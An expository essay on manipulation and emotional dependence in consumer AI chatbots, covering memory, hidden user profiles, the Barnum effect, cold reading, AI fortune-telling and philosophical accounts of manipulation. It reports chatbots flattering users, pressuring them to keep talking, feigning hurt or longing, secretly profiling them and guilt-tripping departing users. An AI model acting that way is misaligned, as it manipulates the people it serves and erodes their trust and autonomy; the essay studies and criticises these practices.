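# Manipulative design and emotional dependence in consumer AI chatbots

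## The products, the features and the question

Consumer AI chatbots are programs that talk with the public, usually in text and sometimes in speech. Nearly all now run on a large language model, which generates a reply piece by piece from patterns in its training text. People use chatbots to draft letters and fix spreadsheets, and also to talk about their marriages, grief and plans. Many chatbots keep notes on the user, send affectionate messages and describe the user's character on request. Some people find these features comforting, while others call them manipulative.

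In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), a study led from ETH Zürich in Switzerland, 22 adults chatted for about a month with "Day", a companion chatbot built for the study. One participant, a business analyst identified as P10, felt understood when Day sent her the message "you're so fried, you can barely form words." Before each session, one language model had used her entire chat history to write a profile of her, advice on how to talk to her and a set of goals for the conversation. A second model then wrote Day's messages using those notes. The consent form had told P10 that she would be talking to an AI, but she learned about the notes only in an interview at the end. She also found Day's recall unsettling, saying that "no friend is gonna remember and retain as much."

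Day is a research prototype instructed to pose as human, so it does not fairly represent any product on sale. But the same exchange would be ordinary on many of those products, and it raises the question of whether features that make a chatbot seem to know its user count as manipulation. Roughly, manipulation means influencing a person by tricking, pressing or exploiting them instead of giving them reasons, though the exact definition is disputed. P10's case is hard because Day's remark may well have been true. She may have been exhausted, and her typing may have shown it. If something went wrong, the problem was probably the impression that somebody had noticed, rather than a false claim about her.

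### Two kinds of chatbot, and how they earn money

Companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, mainly as friends, partners or confidants. They sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for many tasks, but people also use them for personal conversation. Both kinds use much the same technology. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares companion and assistant systems, found that they share memory mechanisms, but assistants keep what helps them continue a task, while companions keep more of the history of the relationship. Some companions also store conclusions about the user that the user never confirmed.

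In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), participants described being cautious with general-purpose chatbots and talking more spontaneously and emotionally with companion chatbots, partly because the companions could draw on past conversations. But the two categories overlap. One interviewee in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) used DeepSeek, a general-purpose chatbot, to write long romances with original characters, in conversations of up to about 1,000 turns.

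The general-purpose products have by far the larger audience. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 2026, puts ChatGPT's at more than 1.2 billion people a week. Figures for companions are older and harder to compare. According to 刘 (2026), in the Chinese news report *一家AI明星公司申请破产* ("A star AI company files for bankruptcy"), a former chief executive of Character.AI said that over 20 million people a month used the platform, for an average of 75 minutes a day. Those figures are apparently from 2025. MiniMax, the company behind the companion app Talkie, counts more than 212 million individual users to date, but across all its products, including video and music tools. If only one in fifty ChatGPT users went to it for company, they would number 24 million a week, more than Character.AI's whole monthly audience on those figures.

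ChatGPT earns money from subscribers and advertisers. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that it has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business seats. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out a plan to test ads on the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan, and to keep more expensive plans free of them. By the end of August, ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives a rate of $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, when holiday advertising probably raised the figure. Companion makers use a similar mix and may add small in-app purchases. MiniMax, for example, lists revenue from subscriptions,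 token-based in-app purchases and online marketing, though the list covers the company as a whole.

Longer use can bring in more money under any of these arrangements. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers pay by the view or by the click, and their ads appear below ChatGPT's responses. More responses therefore create more places for ads. Users who buy tokens to chat spend more when they chat more, and subscribers with a daily habit are presumably slower to cancel. These are inferences from how the companies charge, but OpenAI says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The company also says it tries to keep ads out of sensitive conversations, and its *Ad policies* list grief, loneliness and relationship distress as forms of personal vulnerability. If those safeguards cover conversations about these subjects and work as intended, such conversations bring in no advertising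 revenue directly, however long they are.

Supplying conversation also costs money. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points to computing costs that rise with every exchange. Character.AI's 75 minutes of daily use went with revenue of just over $30 million a year, or about $1.50 per monthly user. In October 2026 the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company cites its "large and engaged user base" but says it cannot generate enough cash to continue in its present form. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), it had by then already made the product worse for users and was still burning cash. The company blamed possible litigation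 and dealings with regulators as well as costs, so its bankruptcy is poor evidence that engagement is never profitable, though extra chat time can't be assumed to add profit.

### The features in dispute

Conversational memory gets the most attention. The product saves information from earlier conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones. "It feels like he is a real person," one companion user told the interviewers for *Before Bringing It Up*. But *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion and found that only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything from outside the current thread. The sample is small, and two of the ten people account for most of the messages, but the figure suggests that memory may matter more to how the relationship feels than to whether the replies make sense.

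Chatbots also describe their users' character, sometimes on request and sometimes in notes the user never sees. Day's hidden profile of one participant began with "a highly reflective and empathetic individual with a strong sense of social conscience", a description that would please most people. When Behnam and colleagues had AI systems write portraits of users from their chat histories, the systems added traits the users had not revealed.

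Simulated care covers a chatbot's expressions of affection, concern, longing or hurt. It can affect people even when they know they are talking to an AI. P10 knew Day was an AI, but at one point she still thought she had hurt its feelings and needed to make up for it.

Some companion chatbots send users unprompted messages. Miru, one of the companion systems in *A Life of Its Own*, records how the user responded to earlier ones.

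Chatbots can also give horoscope, tarot and birth-chart readings, which treat a star sign, a draw of cards or the position of the planets at the user's birth as a guide to character or prospects. These readings are a useful test case because they can feel personal even to a first-time user, without the chatbot needing any memory of earlier conversations.

### What makes a pattern dark

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for website designs that trick people into things they did not mean to do, such as signing up for a recurring charge. A design can steer people without being a dark pattern. For example, a paper from the computing society ACM (2023) gives enrolling workers in a retirement plan by default as a common example of a "nudge", a push that leaves people free to choose otherwise.

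*What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?* (2021), by Arunesh Mathur, Mihir Kshirsagar and Jonathan Mayer, distinguishes dark patterns from other designs on descriptive and moral grounds. The descriptive grounds concern how a design alters a choice. It may make one option much harder to take than another, remove options, hide its influence or treat some users worse than others. It may also create false beliefs, or hide or delay information that people need. The moral grounds concern why the design is objectionable. It may harm the individual, harm the public (by weakening competition, for instance), defeat the aims of regulation, or undermine autonomy, a person's ability to make their own choices.

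A design can clearly fit the descriptive half and leave the moral half open. For example, Day's notes on P10 were a hidden influence on her conversations, but that does not settle whether they harmed her or took any choice away from her.

On a website, a manipulative pattern is usually part of the layout, such as a tiny grey "cancel" link, and an investigator can take a screenshot of it. In a chatbot, the pattern can be a sentence. When another participant in the Day study, P12, tried to close a topic, the chatbot replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now..." The reply works a little like a pop-up that asks whether you are sure you want to leave, though nobody scripted it. In one of Day's two modes, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to stay on a topic despite attempts to deflect it, but they left the phrasing to the model.

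Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, attribute such a sentence to several influences: the training data, the company's later adjustments to the model, its standing instructions and safety rules, and whatever the user has just typed. A dark pattern can therefore appear without anyone intending it, and can appear in one conversation but not the next. Joshi and colleagues still do not excuse the companies. They argue that some platforms show patterns that others lack, which points to design choices. They judge patterns from the user's standpoint and count a pattern as dark whether or not anyone intended it. This use of the term is broader than the legal one, and it is contestable because it implies that a company can manipulate people unintentionally.

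### Attachment and emotional dependence

Arguments about companion chatbots often confuse attachment with emotional dependence. Attachment is an emotional bond with a chatbot, and it need not be harmful. A person can look forward to a nightly chat, miss it on holiday and still have a full life. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs, where the user finds the reliance hard to reduce and it displaces other relationships or activities. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers' overreliance on companions, reflects this distinction in its advice to designers. It advises them to recognise that attentive, tailored replies can strengthen attachment, and to avoid using memory "to manufacture exclusivity or dependency".

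Researchers measure attachment and dependence mostly by questionnaire. *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio, 2025) measures attachment with a scale adapted from the psychology of human bonds. The scale scores people on anxiety, such as needing reassurance from the AI, and on avoidance, which is discomfort with getting close to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Fang and colleagues, 2025) measures dependence on chatbots with a nine-item scale of affective dependence that psychologists had built for relationships between people. It measures loneliness, problematic use and time with other people separately.

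The separate measure of time with other people is needed because a high craving score does not show that the chatbot has replaced any of that time. People can say on a questionnaire that they would struggle to cut down, but testing this would require them to try.

Neither condition is unique to modern language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Prospect's *Your chatbot doesn’t love you* (2025) quotes his account of one rule, which turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means. Users still felt heard. Weizenbaum later recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began to converse with it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. ELIZA had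 no profile of her and almost no memory, and her wish for privacy did not come from a belief that the program was a person.

### Three views, and the facts that divide them

People who look at these features tend to reach one of three views. The first is that feigned understanding is itself manipulation, because a program that makes someone feel known has misled them, even if its words are kind. The second is that it is welcome comfort and play, which adults can enjoy as they enjoy a novel or a tarot deck. The third view falls between these and holds that a bond is innocent until a company exploits it, for example to keep someone from leaving or to sell them something.

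Part of the disagreement is moral, and no experiment will remove it, but much of it depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether feeling known makes users dependent. If it does, the defence from comfort and play is much weaker, and if it does not, critics have to rest their case on the deception alone. The second is whether products exploit attachment, and whether anyone must intend it. Until that is answered, the middle view is of little use in judging a particular chatbot. The third is whether knowing that one is talking to a machine protects the user. Defenders of comfort and play need the answer to be mostly yes. In the Day study, the researchers eventually showed all 22 participants the hidden profiles, goals and strategies. Half of them then viewed Day's apparent learning more critically, but 16 still credited it with adapting to them.

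## How a chatbot comes to seem to know its user

A chatbot can seem to know its user because it has real information about them, either saved from earlier conversations or inferred from the way they write. It can also seem to know them with almost no information, by making statements that nearly anyone would accept as true of themselves. A single reply can mix the two, and the user can't tell from the wording which statements are based on real information.

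### How conversational memory works

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software has to store information about the user. ChatGPT is a good example because OpenAI documents its memory in some detail.

Saved memory, from 2024, is the oldest part of the system. During a conversation, the model can write a short note about the user, which the software stores. In *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to print its instructions for doing this, which were to send anything worth keeping to a tool called "bio". When Willison asked ChatGPT to remember that he liked cheese, a note of this appeared in his settings.

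*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without being asked, based on a search of the message before each note for words such as "remember" or "save". About half of the notes (52%) recorded psychological details such as feelings, wishes or beliefs. One described a user's fear of failure, especially over major career decisions. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless asked, yet it had saved health information about 35% of the participants.

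Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the notes were based directly on what the user had told the chatbot. The study's percentages are approximate, because a language model did much of the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data.

ChatGPT relies less on saved notes than it once did. In April 2025, it began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process goes through many conversations and writes a running summary of what may be useful later. A more capable version, released in mid-2026, revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a page where users can read and correct the summary, under headings such as work, hobbies and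 travel.

When the user sends a message, the software may search for relevant stored information. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources: past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. The software then adds what it selects to the prompt, the full text the model receives before generating a reply. The user normally sees only their own message. Other users get replies from the same model, but with different personal information in the prompt.

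Memory can make a chatbot's answers very specific. In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a general shopping list. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two models of flash, recommends one trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that scores on OpenAI's factual recall tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, so about one test in six still went wrong.

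### Guessing traits from the way people write

A model can also work out things that nobody has told it. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested this on 566 Americans. Each participant sent 15 messages to a chatbot running on GPT-4, then filled in a standard 60-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers then gave GPT-4 each transcript and asked it to score the same traits. They repeated the scoring three times and took the average.

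Some participants talked to a chatbot set up as a plain "helpful assistant", some to one told to get to know them, and some to one told to assess their personality and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them." The table gives the average correlation between GPT-4's scores and the participants' own, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The last column converts this into how often GPT-4 would correctly place a person in the upper or lower half on a trait, compared with 50 times in 100 by chance, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

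| Instruction to the chatbot | Average correlation | Correct half, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Act as a helpful assistant | 0.117 | about 54 |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 | about 57 |
| Assess the user's personality in secret | 0.443 | about 65 |

An ordinary session with an assistant revealed very little about the user, and even the secret assessment was wrong about a third of the time. The model and the scoring were the same throughout, so the improvement came from what the chatbot asked about. Participants found the secret assessment about as natural and pleasant as the friendly chat.

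Current products could probably do better, since GPT-4 is an old model and 15 messages are few compared with years of stored conversations. But the test measured broad, stable traits, not whether a model can tell that someone is exhausted tonight or privately thinking of leaving a marriage. Remarks about things like these are more likely to make a person feel known.

### The Barnum effect

People can feel known without any of this technology. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes a demonstration that the psychologist Bertram Forer ran on his introductory class. He told the students about his questionnaire on hobbies, reading and ambitions, and they asked to take it. A week after they took it, each of the 39 students received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. They rated how well it revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5, then marked each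 of its 13 statements as true, false or uncertain.

The average rating was 4.26. All 39 sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. When he read the first statement aloud and asked who had something similar in their sketch, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

Students accepted some statements much more often than others. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and 35 that they were "disciplined and self-controlled outside" but worried and insecure inside. Only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. On average, students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. Sixteen rated the sketch a perfect 5, but only two had marked every statement true, so at least 14 gave it the top rating after doubting or rejecting part of it. All but one student rated the questionnaire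 itself 4 or 5.

Forer argued that a person's agreement with a description of themselves cannot validate it if the description fits everybody. Psychologists later named this readiness to accept vague statements the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody. The effect still occurs, including among psychology students. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports that, of 2,269 psychology students who took a fake personality test online, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

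*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews several decades of experiments on what makes the effect stronger. Flattery strengthens it in nearly every study. Telling people that the description is specifically about them also strengthens it. In *Cold Reading* (1977), the psychologist Ray Hyman gives typical figures for this second finding from experiments by C. R. Snyder and his colleagues. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated a stock sketch between 3 and 4 when told it was true of people in general, and around 4.5 when told it was written for them personally.

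The evidence on whether a source's authority matters is mixed. Dickson and Kelly concluded that the status of the person delivering the sketch mattered only when the sketch was unflattering, since people accept flattering ones from anyone. But in an experiment of Hyman's, students rated a sketch higher overall when they thought it came from a new Harvard personality test than from an astrologer, although both groups agreed equally with the individual statements. The astrology group explained that the statements would fit anyone. A respectable source may therefore have less effect on whether people agree with a sketch than on whether they consider that it would fit others too. Whether a computer or a person had scored the test made no significant difference in the studies that Dickson and Kelly reviewed, but those studies used printouts and handwriting, so the finding may not apply to a chatbot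 that responds to its user.

People accept many of the statements because the statements fit and because they have nothing to compare them with. Dickson and Kelly reject the conclusion that people are gullible. When researchers asked people directly whether a sketch described them as unique individuals, they could often see that it did not. They rated Barnum sketches as more accurate than real test results, but less individual. People notice this less often when they are not asked. In a study that Hyman describes, 44 students each received a stock sketch and one that two psychologists had written from the student's test results, and 26 chose the stock sketch as the better likeness. Hyman thought this showed that general statements are more persuasive than tailored ones, but 26 out of 44 is close enough to half that the students may have been guessing.

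The effect also has limits. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites an experiment which suggests that Barnum-like effects have little influence on how highly people rate film recommendations. People may be less moved by hearing that a film was chosen for them than by hearing a description of themselves.

### Cold reading, by people and by machines

Fortune-tellers knew this long before psychologists did. They use a method called cold reading to persuade strangers that they know all about them. Hyman, who had practised it himself, describes it as a mixture of stock statements and detective work. The fortune-teller notes the client's age, clothes, hands and speech, guesses what is troubling them, states the guess in general terms and watches for a reaction. The fortune-teller becomes more specific if the client responds, and moves on if the client stiffens or looks blank.

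Much of the information comes from the client. In what Hyman calls "fishing", the reader phrases a statement as a question, waits for the answer, and later presents it as an insight. Clients tend to forget that they were the source. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reader whose client did three-quarters of the talking. Afterwards the client insisted that she had not said a word, and praised the reader for telling her things she had said herself.

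A palm reader can sincerely believe in the readings. Hyman began reading palms as a teenager without believing in it, but satisfied customers convinced him that it worked. Then, at a colleague's suggestion, he told clients the opposite of what the lines indicated, and the readings were as successful as before.

Hyman also called Weizenbaum's computer program ELIZA "a primitive cold reader", because it returned the patient's own words and used stock phrases when it had no suitable reply. Nearly half a century later, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) made the same comparison with ChatGPT and offered an explanation. Companies refine their chatbots using ratings of the replies. If replies that feel accurate earn better ratings, he suggests, then training is in effect optimising for the Barnum effect.

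Bjarnason expanded this into an essay that summer. He argues that raters often lack time and expert knowledge, so they judge by tone, and the model learns to produce text that sounds specific and confident. Users then read their own situation into the text. He doubts that anyone planned this. He thinks the industry discovered the psychic's method by accident and was then fooled by it, as psychics themselves often are.

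The essay also makes a larger claim, that a chatbot's apparent intelligence is the same illusion and its replies are generic. This claim has held up poorly, because a reply that tells a diver which flash trigger fits a particular housing is not generic. *A psychic's con* (2025), a blog post about the essay, complains that its opening primes readers to be sceptical and seems tailored to close off some lines of enquiry. But the smaller claim about training can be true even if the larger one is false. A model can be very capable at technical questions and still have learned that people like to hear they are hard on themselves. Bjarnason offers a plausible mechanism for this but no measurements. Ratings that favour what feels accurate will often favour what is accurate too, and how much they reward flattery is a separate question about sycophancy.

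In October 2024 people were sharing a prompt that asked ChatGPT to tell them one thing about themselves that they might not know. When Willison tried it, ChatGPT had only a handful of notes on him because he usually kept memory switched off. The notes recorded that he programmed in Python on a Mac, gave talks and had built some open-source tools. The answer praised his "consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity" and his natural ability to make robust and resourceful tools. "The illusion instantly fell apart" when he reread the notes, because ChatGPT had taken a list of his projects and added compliments.

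Some readers objected, and Willison partly agreed, writing that someone who had left memory on for longer and talked about more personal things might get a reading with more basis in their personality. The objection is much stronger today because ChatGPT can now draw on years of conversations. The system he was writing about could consult a few notes, the current conversation and the user's own instructions. A reading based on years of conversations might mention the user's sister, an abandoned degree and three drafts of the same resignation letter, so it would be wrong to call it a horoscope.

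Yet specific facts do not necessarily replace general statements, and they may make them more convincing. One of Hyman's rules for readers is that a client who believes the reader could not have learned one thing by normal means will assume that the reader knows everything. Dickson and Kelly mention a similar possibility, that one or two strikingly accurate statements may lead a person to accept all the rest, but they list it as a subject for research, not a finding. If this holds for chatbots, a true remark about the user's resignation letter would make the user more likely to believe a following sentence about a deep need to be taken seriously, which fits almost anyone who has had a job.

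### One sentence with four possible origins

Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "You hide how tired you are." The remark is similar to the one that made P10 feel understood, and the chatbot could have produced it in several ways.

A chatbot's remark that seems to show it knows the user may rest on a stored fact. For example, a user might mention in March that she tells her colleagues she is fine after four hours' sleep. The software keeps a summary of that conversation and later adds it to the prompt, and the model rephrases it.

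Or the model may have inferred it from how she is writing. It has no saved information about her sleep, but tonight her messages are shorter than usual and full of typing errors, and she ends each one with "all good though!" In the model's training text, people who write like that are often tired and pretending to be fine. The chatbot's sentence would sound equally sure whether the guess was good or poor.

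The sentence may also be a Barnum statement, one that fits almost anyone, since most adults are tired fairly often and don't say so. It has the same structure as Forer's line about being self-controlled on the outside and insecure on the inside, which nearly all his students accepted.

Lastly, the model may have invented the sentence because something warm and perceptive would fit at that point in the conversation. The AI systems that wrote portraits of users for Behnam and colleagues added traits in much the same way. This invention is hard to catch because the sentence is about hiding tiredness, so a user who replies that she isn't tired appears to confirm it.

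She cannot tell these origins apart by reading the sentence or judging whether it is true, since it could be true in every case. ChatGPT may list sources under a personalised reply, and a link to the conversation in March would suggest a stored fact. But OpenAI says that the list may not show everything that shaped a response, and that the memory summary can also leave things out, so an empty list does not rule out any of the origins. She could ask the chatbot why it said so, but its answer would also be generated text and might not match what produced the sentence.

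Suppose ten general statements are each true of 80% of people. On average, eight of them will be true of any given stranger. If the statements are independent of one another, the chance that at least six are true is about 97%. A reading that gets eight out of ten right feels like insight into the person, even though it would fit most other people about as well. Real traits are not independent, so real scores would vary more, but the 80% figure is realistic, since Forer's students accepted 78% of his statements.

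A better test is how many people a statement excludes. A statement that is true of 80% of people excludes one person in five, while one that names the make of a diver's camera housing excludes nearly everyone. By that measure, a user learns almost nothing about herself from "You hide how tired you are," even if the chatbot based it on something she said in March. She would see that the software had kept something if it said "You told your team you were fine on the day you'd slept four hours," and she could deny that much more easily if it were false.

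### How AI fortune-telling combines the two

Astrology and tarot chatbots combine both methods and are simple to build. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese versions. Cece, an app with more than 40 million registered users, uses a person's birthday, zodiac sign and *Bazi* to generate daily and monthly forecasts with advice. *Bazi* is a Chinese system for reading a person's fortune from the year, month, day and hour of birth. Cece has also added a paid "AI Virtual Counselor", which it presents as mental health support but Li and colleagues consider in effect a fortune-teller available at all hours. Another Chinese service, Bu Meng Dao, offers AI tarot, zodiac charts and dream interpretation.

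Users do not need a special app. Many give DeepSeek a prompt copied from social media. They typically tell the model that it is a top *Bazi* master, give their birth data, sex and place of residence, and ask it to examine the chart and then verify their life events in detail. Some also ask for tarot, Western astrology and the *Yijing*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, in the same prompt.

The birth data are real information about the user and make the result feel personal, but there is no good reason to think that they reveal anything about character. In an experiment that Hyman describes, people rated a stock sketch about 3.2 out of 5 when told it was generally true for everyone, while those who had first supplied the year and month of their birth for a supposed astrologer rated it 3.76. A chatbot that asks for the hour and town of birth, and then fills half a screen with planetary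 positions, uses a much more elaborate procedure. A tarot draw can also make a result feel personal, even though the card is random. The Barnum effect appears whether a profile supposedly comes from a horoscope, a palm, a set of cards or a proper psychological test, according to an article from the Center for Inquiry (1991), an American sceptics' organisation.

The user's question provides more useful information because it states what is on the user's mind. Hyman advised palm readers to find this out by saying that time was short and letting the client choose which line to have read, such as the heart line or the fate line. If the chatbot has a memory, it may already store the background as well.

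Suppose someone pastes a *Bazi* prompt into a chatbot with memory and asks whether to take a job in another city. Her stored notes include one about a fear of failure over career decisions, like the entry Dash and colleagues found. The reply might run: "Your chart shows a gifted person who hesitates at turning points for fear of choosing wrongly. This year favours movement." The turning point comes from her question and the fear from her stored notes. "Gifted" is a compliment few people would reject, and the forecast is invented and probably matches what she hoped to hear. None of this depends on the chart, yet the chart gets the credit for all of it. The tea-leaf reader's client also mistook the source of her information, but she had supplied it in person during the reading.

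The form of the prompt also encourages fishing. When a model is asked to "verify" events in someone's life, it guesses, the user corrects it, and the next reply builds on the corrections. One commenter quoted by Li and colleagues recommends this: "If the results are off, keep correcting and refining it." Another tried several of the templates in circulation and got a different result from each, which casts doubt on the idea that a birth date determines the reading.

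A reading may also change the person it describes. In a 1974 experiment that Dickson and Kelly report, people read an astrological profile and then answered a personality questionnaire. Those whose profile described them as dominant and fond of change rated themselves higher on both traits than people whose profile described them as the opposite. With a chatbot, this effect could reinforce itself. A user who reads in her "chart" that she fears choosing wrongly may say so in a later conversation about work, and the software may then save it as a fact about her.

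## The view that feigned understanding is manipulation

A chatbot that reads about a user's fear of failure in its saved notes, then tells her it saw that fear in her birth chart, misleads her about how it knew. Critics make a similar complaint about ordinary expressions of sympathy. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that chatbots display false empathy and compassion, creating "a false relationship of trust" that leaves users open to manipulation. On this view, a warm sentence can wrong the user even if she enjoys it and nothing bad follows.

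Whether the charge is fair depends on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with ten things a man might do after failing to change a woman's mind with reasons. These include charming her, nagging her, exaggerating the advantages of his plan, making her feel guilty and letting her know he will sulk. People commonly call all ten manipulation, but they work in such different ways that philosophers have not agreed on a definition.

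### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They call an influence covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. An example would be an advertisement timed to appear when a teenager's messages suggest she feels worthless. But the definition excludes a teenager who openly nags her parents for a new phone, which most people would call manipulative. Some philosophers therefore look for the secrecy in the motive. Radim Belohrad, for instance, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, but the nagging teenager doesn't hide her aim either.

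Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. By these standards, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by feeding him false beliefs and groundless jealousy. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's the most significant "influencer-centered" account, meaning one that applies the influencer's own standards, much as lying depends on what the speaker believes. By this test, the young Ray Hyman stopped manipulating his clients once he came to believe in his own palm readings, although the readings got no better. Other philosophers avoid that result by asking whether the belief or emotion is in fact faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it.

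Sulking and nagging don't trick anyone, and some philosophers class them as pressure. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient takes it to keep on good terms with the doctor, without believing it is the best treatment. He could have refused, but it would have been awkward, so the case lies between persuasion and coercion. Most of these philosophers claim only that such pressure is enough for manipulation, and accept that there are other kinds. Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that manipulative pressure works only on people who act against their own better judgement. Acting that way is a mistake, as is falling for a trick, so manipulation in general would be the attempt to get someone to make a mistake.

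In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. He imagines Zaire, an online marketer who has no plans for children and sees more and more baby advertisements as she approaches 30. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her choice. Klenk also points out that if manipulation ends when the victim notices it, then, oddly, victims who could have noticed it seem partly to blame, and teaching the public to be alert seems like a complete remedy.

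By Klenk's own definition, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have to do so. The manipulator may know that good reasons exist, but he would have used the same method even if it revealed none of them. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" made people think of someone lazy, and many manipulators are schemers. He does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents steer small children.

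### Three sentences

Suppose a chatbot with memory tells a user, "I remember your interview is tomorrow." A companion chatbot tells another user, who has been away for a week, "I missed you." A third user asks a tarot chatbot about a former partner and reads, "The cards show he will come back." The table shows the result of applying each account to these cases.

| Manipulation as | "I remember your interview is tomorrow" | "I missed you" | "The cards show he will come back" |
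|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only with a hidden purpose | Only with a hidden purpose | Yes, if she trusts the cards |
| Inducing faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Hardly | Yes, if she takes it seriously | Yes, if she takes it seriously |
| Pressure | No | Yes, mildly | No |
| Careless influence | Depends on why the company uses it | Yes | Yes |

The interview reminder is true and gives the user a reason to prepare. None of the accounts counts it as manipulation in itself, but a company could still use it manipulatively. A company might find that users return more often when the chatbot mentions something personal, and so instruct the model to put one personal detail in every greeting. Some greetings would mention an interview, and the user would be glad of the reminder, but others would mention her dead dog. Klenk's definition covers both, because the company would have used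 the detail whether or not it gave her a reason for anything. The same sentence could therefore be innocent in one product and manipulative in another, and the user could not tell which.

"I missed you" is a clearer case because it describes a feeling. The software may have recorded the user's absence, but we have no good reason to think it longed for her, so any guilt or tenderness she feels about leaving it alone is misplaced. The sentence also puts some pressure on her by implying that her absence hurt someone and that coming back will put it right. P10, in the study of the chatbot Day, felt this kind of pressure when she thought she had hurt Day's feelings and had to make up for it. Only the hidden-influence account leaves room for doubt, because the user can see that the sentence appeals to her feelings. Defenders of that account would say that if she gives in, she has acted on a bad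 reason but no one has manipulated her. They would call it manipulation if the company had sent the message because her use was falling and had disguised it as affection.

The man might come back, as the tarot reading predicted. The user's belief would then be true, and Noggle would have no objection to it. But she would still have given her attention to a random card when she should have been thinking about what the man had said and done. Klenk's definition handles the case more simply, since a random card can't reveal a reason to expect anyone. The influence is also hidden from her if she thinks the answer came from the cards, when it came from her own question and a guess about what she hoped to hear, although nobody has pressed her to do anything.

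Real messages can combine several of these features. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to users about to delete their accounts. It warned that they would lose everything, including their chats and "the love that we shared". The warning about the chats was presumably accurate and useful, but the part about love gave users no useful information and made leaving feel like a break-up. Because the message appeared on the company's own deletion screen, it is also hard to excuse as something a character said in a story.

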